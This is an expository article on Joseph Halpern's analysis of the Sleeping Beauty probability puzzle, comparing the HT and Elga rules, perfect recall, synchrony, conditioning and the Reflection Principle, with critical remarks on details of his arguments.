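# Halpern's asynchronous-systems analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem

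## The puzzle and Halpern's model of it

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability in which a person wakes up without knowing what day it is. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it, so a Tuesday waking feels exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows these rules in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

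There are two main answers. Halfers hold that Beauty should say 1/2, because the coin is fair and waking teaches her nothing that bears on it. She already knew on Sunday that she would wake at some point and not know the day. Thirders hold that she should say 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment 100 times, she would wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings would follow heads.

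In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2004) argued that the puzzle arises mainly because Beauty doesn't know what time it is, a condition computer scientists call asynchrony. Many writers took the puzzle to be about forgetting, but Halpern thought the memory-erasing drug mattered much less.

The puzzle was by then about twenty years old. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised cases of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker later supplied the name. The economics paper *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) used a version of it as its fifth example. Piccione and Rubinstein got 1/3 by asking how often each waking would come up over many repetitions, and 1/2 by dividing the probability of each coin outcome among the wakings that follow it. They had no firm view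 about which was right. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) then brought the case to philosophers as one where uncertainty about the world (how did the coin land?) is mixed with uncertainty about one's own place in it (is today Monday?), and Elga argued for 1/3.

Halpern came to the Sleeping Beauty problem from distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together by sending each other messages. He taught at Cornell from 1996 until his death in February 2026, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026) reports that his paper with Yoram Moses on knowledge in distributed environments won both the Gödel Prize and the Dijkstra Prize. This work treated each computing process as an agent that knows some facts and not others. The approach became a standard way to establish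 that complex distributed systems work correctly, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph Y. Halpern* notes.

Processes of this kind often have no common clock, and they throw away old records to save space, or sometimes because they are not allowed to keep them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a driving assistant that must judge how skilled the driver is but may not store information about that person. So Beauty's situation, though bizarre for a human being, is fairly ordinary for a program, and Halpern already had a formalism for it.

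### From the story to a set of runs

Halpern's formalism gives each agent a local state, which is all the information she has at a given moment, including what she sees, what she remembers and what she can read off her watch if she has one. In his simplest model, Beauty has three local states, which we can label "before", "awake" and "after". The state of the environment contains anything else that matters, which here is how the coin landed.

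A snapshot of the whole situation, such as "tails, and Beauty is awake", consists of an environment state and every agent's local state. A run is a sequence of these snapshots from time 0 onwards, which makes it one complete possible history. A point is a run together with a time. A system is the set of runs that the description of the problem allows.

The agent's local state at time m in run r is r(m). She cannot tell the point (r, m) from the point (r′, m′) exactly when r(m) = r′(m′). Her information set contains all the points she cannot tell apart from her actual one, and she knows something if it is true at every point in that set. The times m and m′ may differ, as they do for Beauty.

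Her story gives two runs, so call this the two-run model:

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads run | before | awake | after | |
| Tails run | before | awake | awake | after |

In the tails run, Beauty wakes on Monday at time 1 and on Tuesday at time 2. Her local state is "awake" at three points, (heads, 1), (tails, 1) and (tails, 2), which together form her information set on waking. At each point she knows that she is awake and that if the coin landed heads, it is Monday, because both statements are true at all three points. She does not know how the coin landed or what day it is.

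In philosophy, the near equivalent of a point is David Lewis's centred possible world, a possible world with a "now" (and a "me") marked in it. Halpern remarks that philosophers and economists have nonetheless tended to reason about whole histories. Computer scientists routinely evaluate statements at points because they need to talk about what is true while a program is running.

Because the coin is fair, each run has probability 1/2. Halfers and thirders disagree about how much probability each of the three points should get, which the coin's fairness does not settle.

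### Clocks and memory

The usual way to revise a probability is conditioning, which means discarding the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number drops 1, 3 and 5, and raises the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3 each. Conditioning only removes possibilities, but Beauty considers two points possible on Sunday and three when she wakes. Her case therefore lacks something that conditioning normally relies on, and Halpern's framework offers two candidates for what that is.

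A system is synchronous if agents always know the time, which means that all the points in an information set have the same time. Suppose an agent tosses two coins, one after the other, and writes down each result. She can count the entries to know how many tosses there have been, so the system is synchronous. If she writes down only the heads, the system is asynchronous, because a blank page could mean that she hasn't started, or that she has tossed one tail, or two.

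The other is perfect recall. Halpern lists the local states an agent has gone through so far and leaves out consecutive repetitions, so x, x, y, x, x becomes x, y, x. An agent has perfect recall if her current local state always determines this shortened list. Suppose an agent sees a coin land heads at time 1 and has forgotten the result by time 2, although she still remembers the toss and knows the time. She would be in the same state at time 2 if she had seen tails, so she lacks perfect recall.

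The two properties are independent. The forgetful agent always knows the time. The agent who writes down only heads can't tell which toss produced an H, but she never forgets anything in Halpern's sense. If her page shows one H, her shortened list must be "blank, H", whichever toss it came from.

When a system has both properties, the set of runs the agent considers possible never grows. In a synchronous system the agent always knows the time, so no local state occurs twice in the same run. The shortened list therefore has one entry for every moment so far. With perfect recall, two points with the same local state at time m + 1 have the same list, including the entry for time m. So any run the agent considers possible at m + 1 is one she considered possible at m, which makes conditioning a suitable way to update her probabilities.

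Beauty lacks synchrony, since her waking information set contains points at both time 1 and time 2. Surprisingly, she has perfect recall in the two-run model. Her list is "before, awake" at (heads, 1) and (tails, 1). At (tails, 2) the full list is "before, awake, awake", which becomes "before, awake" when the repetition is removed. The list is therefore the same at all three points, and it is also the same at the end of both runs.

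This is an odd claim to make about a woman who has just taken an amnesia drug. It arises because the model leaves out her sleep, which happens between the points. Halpern acknowledges this and tells a second story that fits the same two runs and makes the claim sound more natural. In this story there is no drug or sleep, and the agent knows about the coin toss. One step passes before the experiment ends if the coin lands heads, and two pass if it lands tails. She doesn't notice time passing, so the second step after tails leaves her in the same local state as the first. She faces the same three points as before, though she has forgotten nothing.

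If we add Beauty's sleep back to the model, she no longer has perfect recall. The tails run becomes "before, asleep, awake, asleep, awake, asleep, after". At the Monday waking her list is "before, asleep, awake". At the Tuesday waking it is "before, asleep, awake, asleep, awake", with no neighbouring repetitions to remove. Her local state is "awake" both times, so it doesn't determine the list. Perfect recall also fails in Halpern's four-run model, which adds runs where Beauty learns on Monday that it is Monday. Halpern accepts that whether Beauty has perfect recall depends partly on the model, and says he chose the version without sleep to stress that recall is not really the issue.

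### Is forgetting the culprit?

The puzzle disappears if Beauty either knows what day it is or keeps her memory. If she takes the drug but has a calendar by the bed, on Monday she knows that it is Monday and has no reason to favour either side of the coin, and on Tuesday she knows that it landed tails. If she has neither the calendar nor the drug, on Tuesday she remembers having woken already and works out that it must be Tuesday.

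The drug matters in the original story because without it, Beauty could use her memory of Monday to tell what day it is. In the second story nobody forgets anything, but the time is still unknown and the same three points remain. Amnesia is therefore one way of causing the ignorance of the time that both versions share, and to that extent Halpern's diagnosis holds up.

Game theorists nevertheless count Beauty's case as one of imperfect recall. The central example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper is an absentminded driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit but cannot tell, on reaching an exit, whether it is the first or the second. They define absentmindedness as a single path through a decision problem passing through the same information set twice, as Beauty's tails run does. They say a problem has perfect recall if the person has the same "experience" at all points in an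 information set, where her experience is the sequence of information sets she has met and the actions she took at them. At the first exit, the driver's experience contains only the information set. At the second, it contains the information set, the decision to drive on, and the information set again. These experiences differ, so the driver's recall is imperfect. The same is true of Beauty, provided she does something on waking, such as answer the researchers' question.

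Halpern says otherwise in a footnote. He acknowledges that game theorists define perfect recall slightly differently, since they require agents to remember their actions, but says that Beauty has perfect recall in the two-run model under both definitions. This looks like a mistake given Piccione and Rubinstein's wording. It could be right only if Beauty made no choice on waking, but then she would have no information sets in their sense, because they assign those only to moments of decision. The formal disagreement is tiny, though, since it concerns only whether "awake, awake" counts as one entry or two.

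Some of the game theorists' own work separates the ordering of events in time from memory. Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, broke perfect recall into components, which Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, restate as three independent properties. A player remembers her own earlier actions, she keeps whatever information she once had, and her information sets have an unambiguous order in time. The last property requires, among other things, that no information set come later than itself. Beauty's waking information set does come later than itself in the tails run, and this is where Schlegel and Sun place absentmindedness. She loses no information, though, because she can't exclude any of the three points on either Monday or Tuesday. Ritzberger's earlier working paper, *Perfect Recall*, also concludes that rationality does not guarantee the ordering in time.

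This is close to Halpern's diagnosis in different terms, though the two don't match exactly. Schlegel and Sun test whether a player remembers her actions by asking whether she could divide her information more finely by using her own past choices. Beauty could, because she would know that today is Tuesday if she had access to an answer she gave on Monday. On a literal reading, she therefore fails the memory test for actions as well, and Schlegel and Sun allow that absentmindedness can be seen as another type of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein never tied imperfect recall to amnesia. Their driver may fail to realise that this is the 17th exit because he has lost count, or because he cannot work it out despite a perfect mental picture of every intersection.

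The older definitions make the label look even less important. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, point out that Harold Kuhn in 1953 and Reinhard Selten in 1975 excluded absentmindedness from their definitions of a game. Under those definitions, Beauty's problem isn't a game at all, let alone one with imperfect recall. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, restricted themselves to "timeable" games, in which players always know how many moves have gone by. This rules out absentmindedness, and with it Beauty's problem, but still allows players to forget what they saw or did.

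So the dispute over whether Beauty "has perfect recall" is almost entirely about definitions, since nobody disagrees about which points she can tell apart. Halpern himself later followed the wider usage when he and Pass discussed the absentminded driver as a case of imperfect recall in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*.

Definitions do not settle whether the two-run model is a fair picture of Beauty, or whether Halpern's two stories deserve the same answer. The first question matters because Halpern's positive results about conditioning and about the Reflection Principle (roughly, that a present probability should lie within the range of those one expects to have later) assume perfect recall in his sense, so they cover the two-run model but not the version with sleep in it. The second question arises because tails has different effects in the two stories. In the original,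 it brings a second waking. In the story without the drug, it brings one unbroken stretch of experience that lasts twice as long. A thirder who counts wakings would find one stretch in each run of that story, so someone could reasonably say 1/2 there and 1/3 in the original. The two-run model cannot represent that difference, since it gives both stories the same three points.

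## Two rules for Beauty's probability on waking

Because the coin is fair, each of the two runs has probability 1/2, but on waking Beauty needs probabilities for the three points where she might be. Halpern treated this as a general question about systems, asking how an agent should assign probabilities to the points in her information set when the probability of each run is known.

When an agent always knows the time, the rule for assigning probabilities is fairly uncontroversial. No run passes through an information set more than once, so each point in the set gets the probability of its run, and the agent rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose Alice tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, and then a fair coin. Bob always knows the time. He hears the first result after the second toss and never hears the second result. The two runs that begin with heads each have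 probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If Bob hears that the first coin landed heads, he keeps those two runs and rescales their probabilities to 1/2 each.

Beauty can't copy Bob, because her tails run passes through her information set twice. She can't use only the points that have the correct time, because that rule requires different answers on Monday and Tuesday, and she can't tell the two days apart. On Monday, the rule would leave one heads point and one tails point, so she would give heads 1/2. On Tuesday, it would leave only a tails point, so she would give heads 0.

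### The HT rule and the Elga rule

Halpern considered two ways to extend Bob's rule to agents without a clock. He had proposed one of them with Mark Tuttle in 1993, and we can call it the HT rule after their initials. Beauty finds all the runs that pass through her information set and rescales their probabilities, ignoring how many points each run has there:

HT rule: probability of run r = Pr(r) ÷ (the sum of Pr(s) over all runs s that pass through the set)

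Under the other rule, which Halpern named after Elga, every point takes over the full probability of its run, and Beauty rescales afterwards. If n(s) is the number of points that run s has in the set, then:

Elga rule: probability of each point on r = Pr(r) ÷ (the sum of Pr(s) × n(s) over the same runs)

Suppose the coin lands heads with probability b. Both runs pass through Beauty's information set, so the probability of heads stays b under the HT rule. Under the Elga rule, the one heads point has weight b and the two tails points have weight 1 − b each. The total is b + 2(1 − b) = 2 − b, so the probability of heads is b/(2 − b). For a fair coin, the HT rule gives 1/2 and the Elga rule gives 1/3.

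The gap between the two rules can be much wider. In one of Halpern's examples, the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, and the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. The HT rule leaves the probability of heads at 0.99. Under the Elga rule, heads has weight 0.99 and tails has weight 9,900 × 0.01 = 99, so the probability of tails is about 0.99. The Elga rule therefore takes Beauty from almost certain of heads before she sleeps to almost certain of tails when she wakes, even though she knew she would wake whichever way the coin landed.

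Halpern evidently found this hard to believe. But a thirder can accept it, since about 99% of all wakings would follow tails if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. The example is the original problem with larger numbers, so it makes the thirder's commitment more vivid but gives no new reason to reject it.

By Halpern's Lemma 3.1, the two rules agree exactly when all the runs through the information set (leaving aside any with probability zero) have the same number of points in it. This always holds when the agent has a clock, since each run then has one point there. It can also hold without a clock. If the researchers woke Beauty twice however the coin landed, she still wouldn't know what day it was, but both rules would give heads 1/2. For halfers and thirders to disagree, Beauty must be unsure of the time, and the coin must also affect how many indistinguishable moments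 she goes through.

The original HT rule gives tails 1/2 but does not divide that half between Monday and Tuesday. Halpern and Tuttle made the two tails points "nonmeasurable" because the story does not determine how likely Monday is compared with Tuesday. The pair has a probability, but neither point has one by itself. Many people would split the half equally and give each day 1/4, but this is an added assumption. The Elga rule has the equal split built in, because both tails points inherit the same probability from their run. Lemma 3.1 therefore needs the same assumption to cover single points as well as whole runs.

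*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls the two rules generalised thirding and generalised double halfing, and traces both to Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 work. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) define them in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Generalised thirding divides the probability of reaching a point by the expected number of visits to the information set. Beauty expects 3/2 wakings, so heads gets 1/2 ÷ 3/2 = 1/3. Generalised double halfing divides the probability of a whole path by the probability of visiting the set at least once. Beauty is certain to wake, so heads gets 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2. This second definition matches the original HT rule because it applies to whole paths, and splitting that probability equally extends it to single points. The halfing is "double" because heads has probability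 1/2 both on waking and after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

### Elga's argument and Halpern's reply

Elga did not start from a general rule. He compared the three points in pairs, imagining that Beauty learns a little more after waking.

Suppose Beauty learns that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world would hold on both days, so she should think it equally likely to be either day. Elga concluded that Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails must already have been equally likely before she learned this.

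Suppose instead that she learns it is Monday. Elga pointed out that the researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking, because they need the result only to decide whether to wake her again. The coin would then be a fair one that nobody had tossed yet, so Beauty should give heads 1/2. He again concluded that the two remaining possibilities, Monday-heads and Monday-tails, must have been equally likely before she learned the day. All three points are therefore equally likely, and heads gets 1/3.

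Halpern observed that if Monday-heads and Monday-tails are equally likely, heads can have probability 1/2 only if Tuesday-tails has probability 0, which would be absurd. That assumption about Monday is enough to rule out 1/2, so a halfer gains little by objecting to the equal treatment of the two tails days.

A halfer can instead question Elga's assumption about Monday. If heads has probability 1/2 on waking and the two tails days have 1/4 each, then the probability of heads given Monday is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. More generally, if Monday has a share m of the tails probability, the probability of heads given Monday is 1/(1 + m), which is above 1/2 unless Tuesday's share is zero.

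David Lewis accepted this consequence in his 2001 reply to Elga. He held that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. He argued that this news gives her unusual evidence about the future, which is that she is not yet in it. Many people find it hard to believe that she should favour one side of a fair coin before anyone has tossed it.

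The problem also arises without amnesia if we generalise Lewis's pattern of answers. Kovarik and colleagues describe a game that lasts one or two rounds, depending on a fair coin, with players who forget nothing. A player who knows it is the first round would have to assign a probability of only 1/3 to there being a second.

Halpern avoided this result. He agreed with Elga that Beauty should give heads 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, but denied that this tells us the probability of heads *given* that it is Monday at a time when she hasn't learned it. These positions differ as follows, with an equal split for Halpern:

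| | Heads on waking | Heads given that it is Monday | Heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Halpern, using the HT rule | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Halpern borrowed an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason to show that the probability of something given a fact can differ from its probability on learning that fact. A man thinks his wife is so clever that, given that she is having an affair, he is very unlikely to learn of it. But if he does learn of it, he is certain that he has, because he learns of his own discovery as well as the affair.

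### The four-run model

Halpern made the same point about Beauty with his four-run model. Call the chance that she learns on Monday what day it is a:

| Run | Coin | Monday | Tuesday | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | awake | | (1 − a)/2 |
| 2 | tails | awake | awake | (1 − a)/2 |
| 3 | heads | awake, knows it is Monday | | a/2 |
| 4 | tails | awake, knows it is Monday | awake | a/2 |

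If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she must be in run 3 or run 4. The two runs are equally probable, so the HT rule gives heads probability 1/2, as Halpern said.

He also said that the HT rule gives heads 1/2 when she wakes without learning the day, but this doesn't follow from his definition. On Tuesday in run 4, Beauty has forgotten Monday's information and is in the same local state as when she wakes without learning the day. Her information set therefore includes a point from run 4 as well as the points from runs 1 and 2. The three runs have total probability (2 − a)/2, and run 1 is the only heads run among them, so heads gets (1 − a)/(2 − a).

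This equals 1/2 only in the limit as a approaches 0. If a is 1/10, heads gets 9/19, or about 0.47, and if a is 1/2, it gets 1/3. A waking when Beauty isn't told the day is some evidence for tails, because she is certain to have at least one if the coin lands tails but might have none if it lands heads. If the researchers also told her the day on Tuesday in run 4, that point would drop out of the set and heads would get exactly 1/2.

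The contrast Halpern needed still holds despite the slip. Among the Monday points at which Beauty hasn't learned the day, the heads point has weight (1 − a)/2, and splitting run 2's probability equally gives the tails point (1 − a)/4. The probability of heads given Monday is therefore 2/3 for any a below 1, while the probability of heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday is 1/2.

But this gap appears only under the HT rule. The Elga rule gives heads probability (1 − a)/(3 − 2a) when Beauty doesn't learn the day, and 1/2 both given Monday and on learning that it is Monday. So a thirder can accept the whole model and still treat the last two probabilities as equal, as Elga did. The model shows that a halfer can consistently reject Elga's Monday step, but it gives a thirder no reason to do so. Halpern said that the model left open whether 1/3 was correct.

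Thomason's example doesn't explain the gap either. Suppose the researchers always announce the day one minute after a Monday waking and stay silent on Tuesday. Beauty hears the announcement if and only if it is Monday, so she learns nothing else from it that could bear on the coin. Yet the HT rule with an equal split gives heads a probability of 2/3 conditional on Monday just before the announcement, and 1/2 just after it. Halpern did say that the two probabilities could differ for reasons specific to asynchronous systems, and here they differ because of how the HT rule treats a point that has been ruled out.

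In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham pictures probability as water spread over the points. He arrived at essentially the same rule as Halpern and Tuttle before he knew of theirs. Under centered conditionalization, which he attributes to both Elga and Lewis, the points share one pool. When evidence removes a point, its water goes to all the others in proportion to what they already have. Under his own "compartmentalized conditionalization", walls separate the possible worlds, and water from a lost point stays within its world unless that world has no points left.

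The announcement that it is Monday rules out Tuesday-tails, which had probability 1/4. Under the rule that doesn't let probability move between heads and tails, all of that 1/4 goes to Monday-tails, which rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Lewis has no such restriction, so heads and Monday-tails split the 1/4 in the ratio 2:1, and heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Meacham compartmentalizes probability by possible world because he thinks that merely finding out where you are in the world shouldn't change your view of what the world is like. This is attractive when the two are unrelated, but Elga held that they are related here. On waking, Beauty gives heads probability 0 conditional on its being Tuesday, so the day bears directly on how the coin landed.

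### Coin first or day first?

In 2015 Halpern returned to the problem in the philosophy journal *Ergo* and asked what procedure, or protocol, might have put Beauty in her situation. Hansen's *Existential Bias* (2023) describes the two protocols Halpern considered, in which an imaginary "Nature" decides how the coin lands and what day it is now.

If Nature decides the coin first, heads and tails get probability 1/2 each. The day must be Monday if the coin lands heads, and Monday and Tuesday get 1/4 each if it lands tails. Beauty should therefore give heads 1/2, as under the HT rule with an equal split. If Nature decides the day first, each combination of day and coin gets 1/4. Beauty is awake, which rules out heads on Tuesday, so the other three combinations get 1/3 each, as under the Elga rule. Hansen thinks Halpern's work makes the halfer answer look like the natural result of this approach,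 but acknowledges that Halpern knew protocols alone could not settle the question.

Hansen objects that the story doesn't determine which decision comes first. "First" can't mean earlier in time, because one of the decisions is about what time it is now. The time of the actual toss doesn't settle the order either, since nearly everyone agrees that it doesn't matter whether the researchers toss the coin on Sunday, on Monday or early on Tuesday.

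He also points out that Halpern's protocols differ in a second way. The coin-first protocol never gives heads-and-Tuesday any probability, whereas the day-first protocol gives it some and then removes it because Beauty is awake. Either order can go with either treatment, which makes four protocols. They give heads these probabilities:

| | Heads-and-Tuesday excluded from the start | Heads-and-Tuesday removed afterwards |
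|---|---|---|
| Coin first | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Day first | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows, so the order makes no difference if heads-and-Tuesday has a nonzero initial probability. Halpern's emphasis on the order therefore does not explain the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 in his two protocols.

Hansen calls the 1/4 answer obviously unreasonable, but Halpern favoured a protocol of exactly this kind for the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that humanity will probably end fairly soon. In Hansen's simplified version, history contains either one trillion or two trillion people. Halpern's preferred protocol first decides whether you are in the first or the second trillion, on the ground that "the primary choice is who you are". If you are in the second, history must contain two trillion people. If Monday and Tuesday replace the first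 and second trillion, and tails replaces the longer history, the same protocol gives heads a probability of 1/4.

Hansen's deeper objection is that these protocols assume that the agent must exist, or in Beauty's case that she must be awake. He calls this assumption existential bias. In his own model, the coin and the day are independent, and together they determine whether Beauty is awake. Each of the four combinations starts with probability 1/4. Beauty then conditions on being awake, which rules out heads-and-Tuesday and leaves heads with probability 1/3.

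We can argue for the Elga rule by spreading each run's probability equally over all the times in it, including those when Beauty is asleep, and then conditioning on her information set. This gives the Elga formula. The halfer's obvious objection is that Beauty was never in a position to wonder whether she was awake. Hansen acknowledges that starting points of this kind are controversial and offers another argument that avoids them. He says you should be willing to adopt the probabilities of a rational agent who has all your evidence and whose own existence was never in doubt.

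We might compare Beauty to an observer who stays awake on both days however the coin lands, loses track of which day it is, and then sees that Beauty is awake. The observer would rule out only heads-and-Tuesday and give heads a probability of 1/3. A halfer can reply that the observer learns something on seeing Beauty awake, because the observer might have found her asleep, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep.

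## When conditioning and Reflection hold

Halpern found further support for the HT rule in how an agent's probabilities change over time. On Sunday, Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2. When she wakes, she still assigns it 1/2 under the HT rule, but 1/3 under the Elga rule. Halpern checked both rules against conditioning and the Reflection Principle, which relates an agent's present probabilities to the ones she expects to have later.

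### Conditioning on whole runs

We can't apply conditioning directly to points. Beauty's Sunday information set contains (heads, 0) and (tails, 0), and her waking set contains three different points. In general, an agent's information sets at two successive times are either identical, in which case her probabilities don't change, or disjoint, in which case she has ruled out every point she used to consider possible and has no probability left to rescale. The sets are disjoint even for an agent with a clock, since none of her 3 o'clock points is a 2 o'clock point.

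Halpern compared only the probabilities of run-based events, which hold either at every point in a run or at none. "The coin lands heads" is a run-based event, but "it is Monday" isn't. With this restriction, we can ask whether the agent's beliefs about which run she is in change by conditioning.

Take an agent in some run, and let Kₘ be her information set at time m, Pₘ her probabilities at that time, and U any run-based event. Theorem 4.1 covers agents who have both a clock and perfect recall (their current local state fixes the sequence of states so far):

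Pₘ₊₁(U) = Pₘ(U | K⁻), where K⁻ contains the points immediately before those in Kₘ₊₁

The agent takes her old probabilities, keeps only the points that lead to somewhere she might be now, and rescales. This works because such an agent never goes back to considering a run she has excluded. With a clock, each run also has at most one point in an information set, so her probabilities are always the original run probabilities, rescaled over the runs that remain. Dropping runs in stages therefore gives the same result as dropping them all at once.

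The theorem requires perfect recall. If an agent forgets how her coin landed, her probability for the actual outcome drops from 1 to 1/2, and conditioning can never lower a probability of 1.

Without a clock, K⁻ can be the wrong set to condition on. Suppose the coin landed tails in the two-run model. Beauty's information set contains the same three points on Monday and Tuesday. The points immediately before them are (heads, 0), (tails, 0) and (tails, 1), and of these she considers only (tails, 1) possible on Monday. If she conditioned on K⁻, she would become certain of tails on Tuesday despite having learned nothing.

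Theorem 4.2 replaces K⁻ with a more suitable set. For any agent with perfect recall who uses the HT rule, with or without a clock:

Pₘ₊₁(U) = Pₘ(U | S), where S contains the points in Kₘ that lie on runs passing through Kₘ₊₁

In the example, S contains all three waking points, so heads stays at 1/2. The theorem holds because the HT rule depends only on which runs pass through an information set. If an agent with perfect recall enters a new local state, every run that could have brought her there went through the same earlier states in the same order. All the runs through Kₘ₊₁ therefore also pass through Kₘ, and she can get her new probabilities by dropping some runs and rescaling the others. Because U consists of whole runs, it doesn't matter how she divides a run's probability among its points.

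The Elga rule fails this test when Beauty first wakes. Both runs are still possible, so S contains both Sunday points and conditioning would leave the probability of heads at 1/2. The Elga rule lowers it to 1/3 because the tails run has one point in her Sunday set and two in her waking set.

### From partitions to weighted averages

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle. In the general form that Halpern used, an agent's present probability for an event should lie between the lowest and highest probabilities she might give it at some later time. Halpern treated the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle as essentially a special case, in which an agent who will give an event probability p at the later time, whatever she learns, should already give it probability p.

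Van Fraassen derived the principle from conditioning. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of E₁, …, Eₖ, which together cover every possibility without overlapping. By elementary probability theory,

Pr(U) = Pr(E₁) × Pr(U | E₁) + … + Pr(Eₖ) × Pr(U | Eₖ)

If she is about to learn whether a fair die landed odd or even, her probability for a six will become 0 or 1/3, each with probability 1/2. The average is 1/6, which is her probability now. An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so Reflection follows.

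This argument needs pieces of evidence that don't overlap. When agents know the time, their possible information sets at time m divide the runs into separate groups, but without a clock, the same run can pass through two of these sets at different times. This happens in the earlier example of the agent who tosses two coins and writes down only the heads. After one toss, her page is either blank or shows one H. A blank page is compatible with all four runs. A page with one H is compatible with heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, so these three runs appear in both groups.

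Perfect recall limits how the groups of runs passing through different information sets can overlap. If one run passes through two information sets, the list of states for one set must be an initial part of the list for the other. Every run that reaches the later information set has then passed through the earlier one, so any two groups of runs are either nested or separate. Halpern could therefore keep the largest groups, which cover all the runs without overlapping, and apply van Fraassen's argument to them.

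The result is Theorem 4.3. Let R₀ be the runs the agent considers possible at time 0, and let R₁, …, Rₖ be the groups of runs that go with the different information sets she might have at time m. If she has perfect recall, there are weights α₁, …, αₖ, none of them negative and summing to 1, such that for every event U:

Pr(U | R₀) = α₁ × Pr(U | R₁) + … + αₖ × Pr(U | Rₖ)

Under the HT rule, an agent's probability for a run-based event is just its probability given the runs through her information set. So if P₀ is her present HT probability and Q₁, …, Qₖ are the HT probabilities she might have at time m, Corollary 4.4 follows at once:

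P₀(U) = α₁ × Q₁(U) + … + αₖ × Qₖ(U)

The HT rule satisfies the Reflection Principle in this adjusted form. The form is weaker than van Fraassen's formula because the weights need not be the agent's chances of getting each piece of evidence. For example, a group contained in a larger one can get weight 0, even if the agent has a good chance of being in the corresponding information set at time m.

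The Elga rule violates even this weaker principle on Monday. On Sunday, Beauty assigns heads probability 1/2, but she knows that she will be awake at time 1 and will then assign it 1/3 however the coin lands. Her Sunday value of 1/2 is not an average of later values that are all 1/3, so the Sure-Thing Principle fails too.

The violation disappears if we look at time 2 instead. If the coin landed tails, Beauty is awake again and gives heads 1/3. If it landed heads, her local state is "after". Suppose we extend the heads run by one step, so that both runs end at time 3. The heads run then has two "after" points and the tails run has one, so the Elga rule gives heads 2/3. Sunday's 1/2 lies between 1/3 and 2/3. (Without the extra step, each run would have one "after" point and heads would get 1/2, which also satisfies the principle.)

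The case against the Elga rule therefore depends on singling out Monday. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, doubted this was legitimate, since Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday. If she could notice on Tuesday that nobody had woken her, she would give heads probability 1.

A thirder who wants to keep conditioning needs some possible case in which Beauty's probability for heads ends up above 1/2. *Superconditioning* (2024) explains that we can represent a shift from one probability to a set of possible later ones as conditioning if and only if the shift satisfies a general form of Reflection. If 1/3 is the only value Beauty could end up with, adding detail to the model won't turn her change of mind into conditioning.

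### The prisoner with two clocks

In 2003 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius published several examples in which he thought Reflection failed. Halpern argued that the problem in each is that the agent either lacks perfect recall or doesn't know the time. He also argued that Reflection doesn't fail in one of them, which Arntzenius credited to John Collins.

A prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly. Clock A starts at 6 p.m. and clock B at 7 p.m. He knows that exactly one of them shows the right time and thinks each equally likely to be the one. A fair coin determines whether the light in his cell goes out at midnight. If the coin landed heads, it goes out, and if tails, it stays on. There are four runs, each with probability 1/4:

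| Run | Accurate clock | Coin | Light when A reads 11:30 and B reads 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | heads | on |
| 2 | A | tails | on |
| 3 | B | heads | off |
| 4 | B | tails | on |

When the true time is 11:30, the prisoner's belief depends on which clock is accurate. If clock A is accurate, he sees the readings in the table with the light on. He can exclude only run 3, so he assigns heads probability 1/3. (Halpern's text has 2/3 here, but his own list of points in this information set has one heads point and two tails points.) If clock B is accurate, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30. Both readings are before midnight, so the light gives him no information and he assigns heads probability 1/2. No run has more than one point in either information set, so the HT rule and the Elga rule agree throughout.

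The prisoner's initial probability of heads is 1/2. This is a weighted average of 1/3 and 1/2 only if the 1/3 has a weight of 0 and the 1/2 a weight of 1, so Corollary 4.4 holds only with these extreme weights. They look odd because each clock is equally likely to be right, so the prisoner has an even chance of being in either information set at 11:30. Using those chances as weights would give an average of 5/12. He can therefore predict that his probability of heads will be lower on average at 11:30 than it is now, but he doesn't lower it now.

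Halpern replied that the oddness comes from habits of thought that suit agents with clocks. The prisoner is certain to see the 10:30 and 11:30 readings with the light on at some time, and he has a 3/4 chance of seeing the 11:30 and 12:30 readings with the light on at some time. These chances add up to 7/4, so they can't be the weights in an average.

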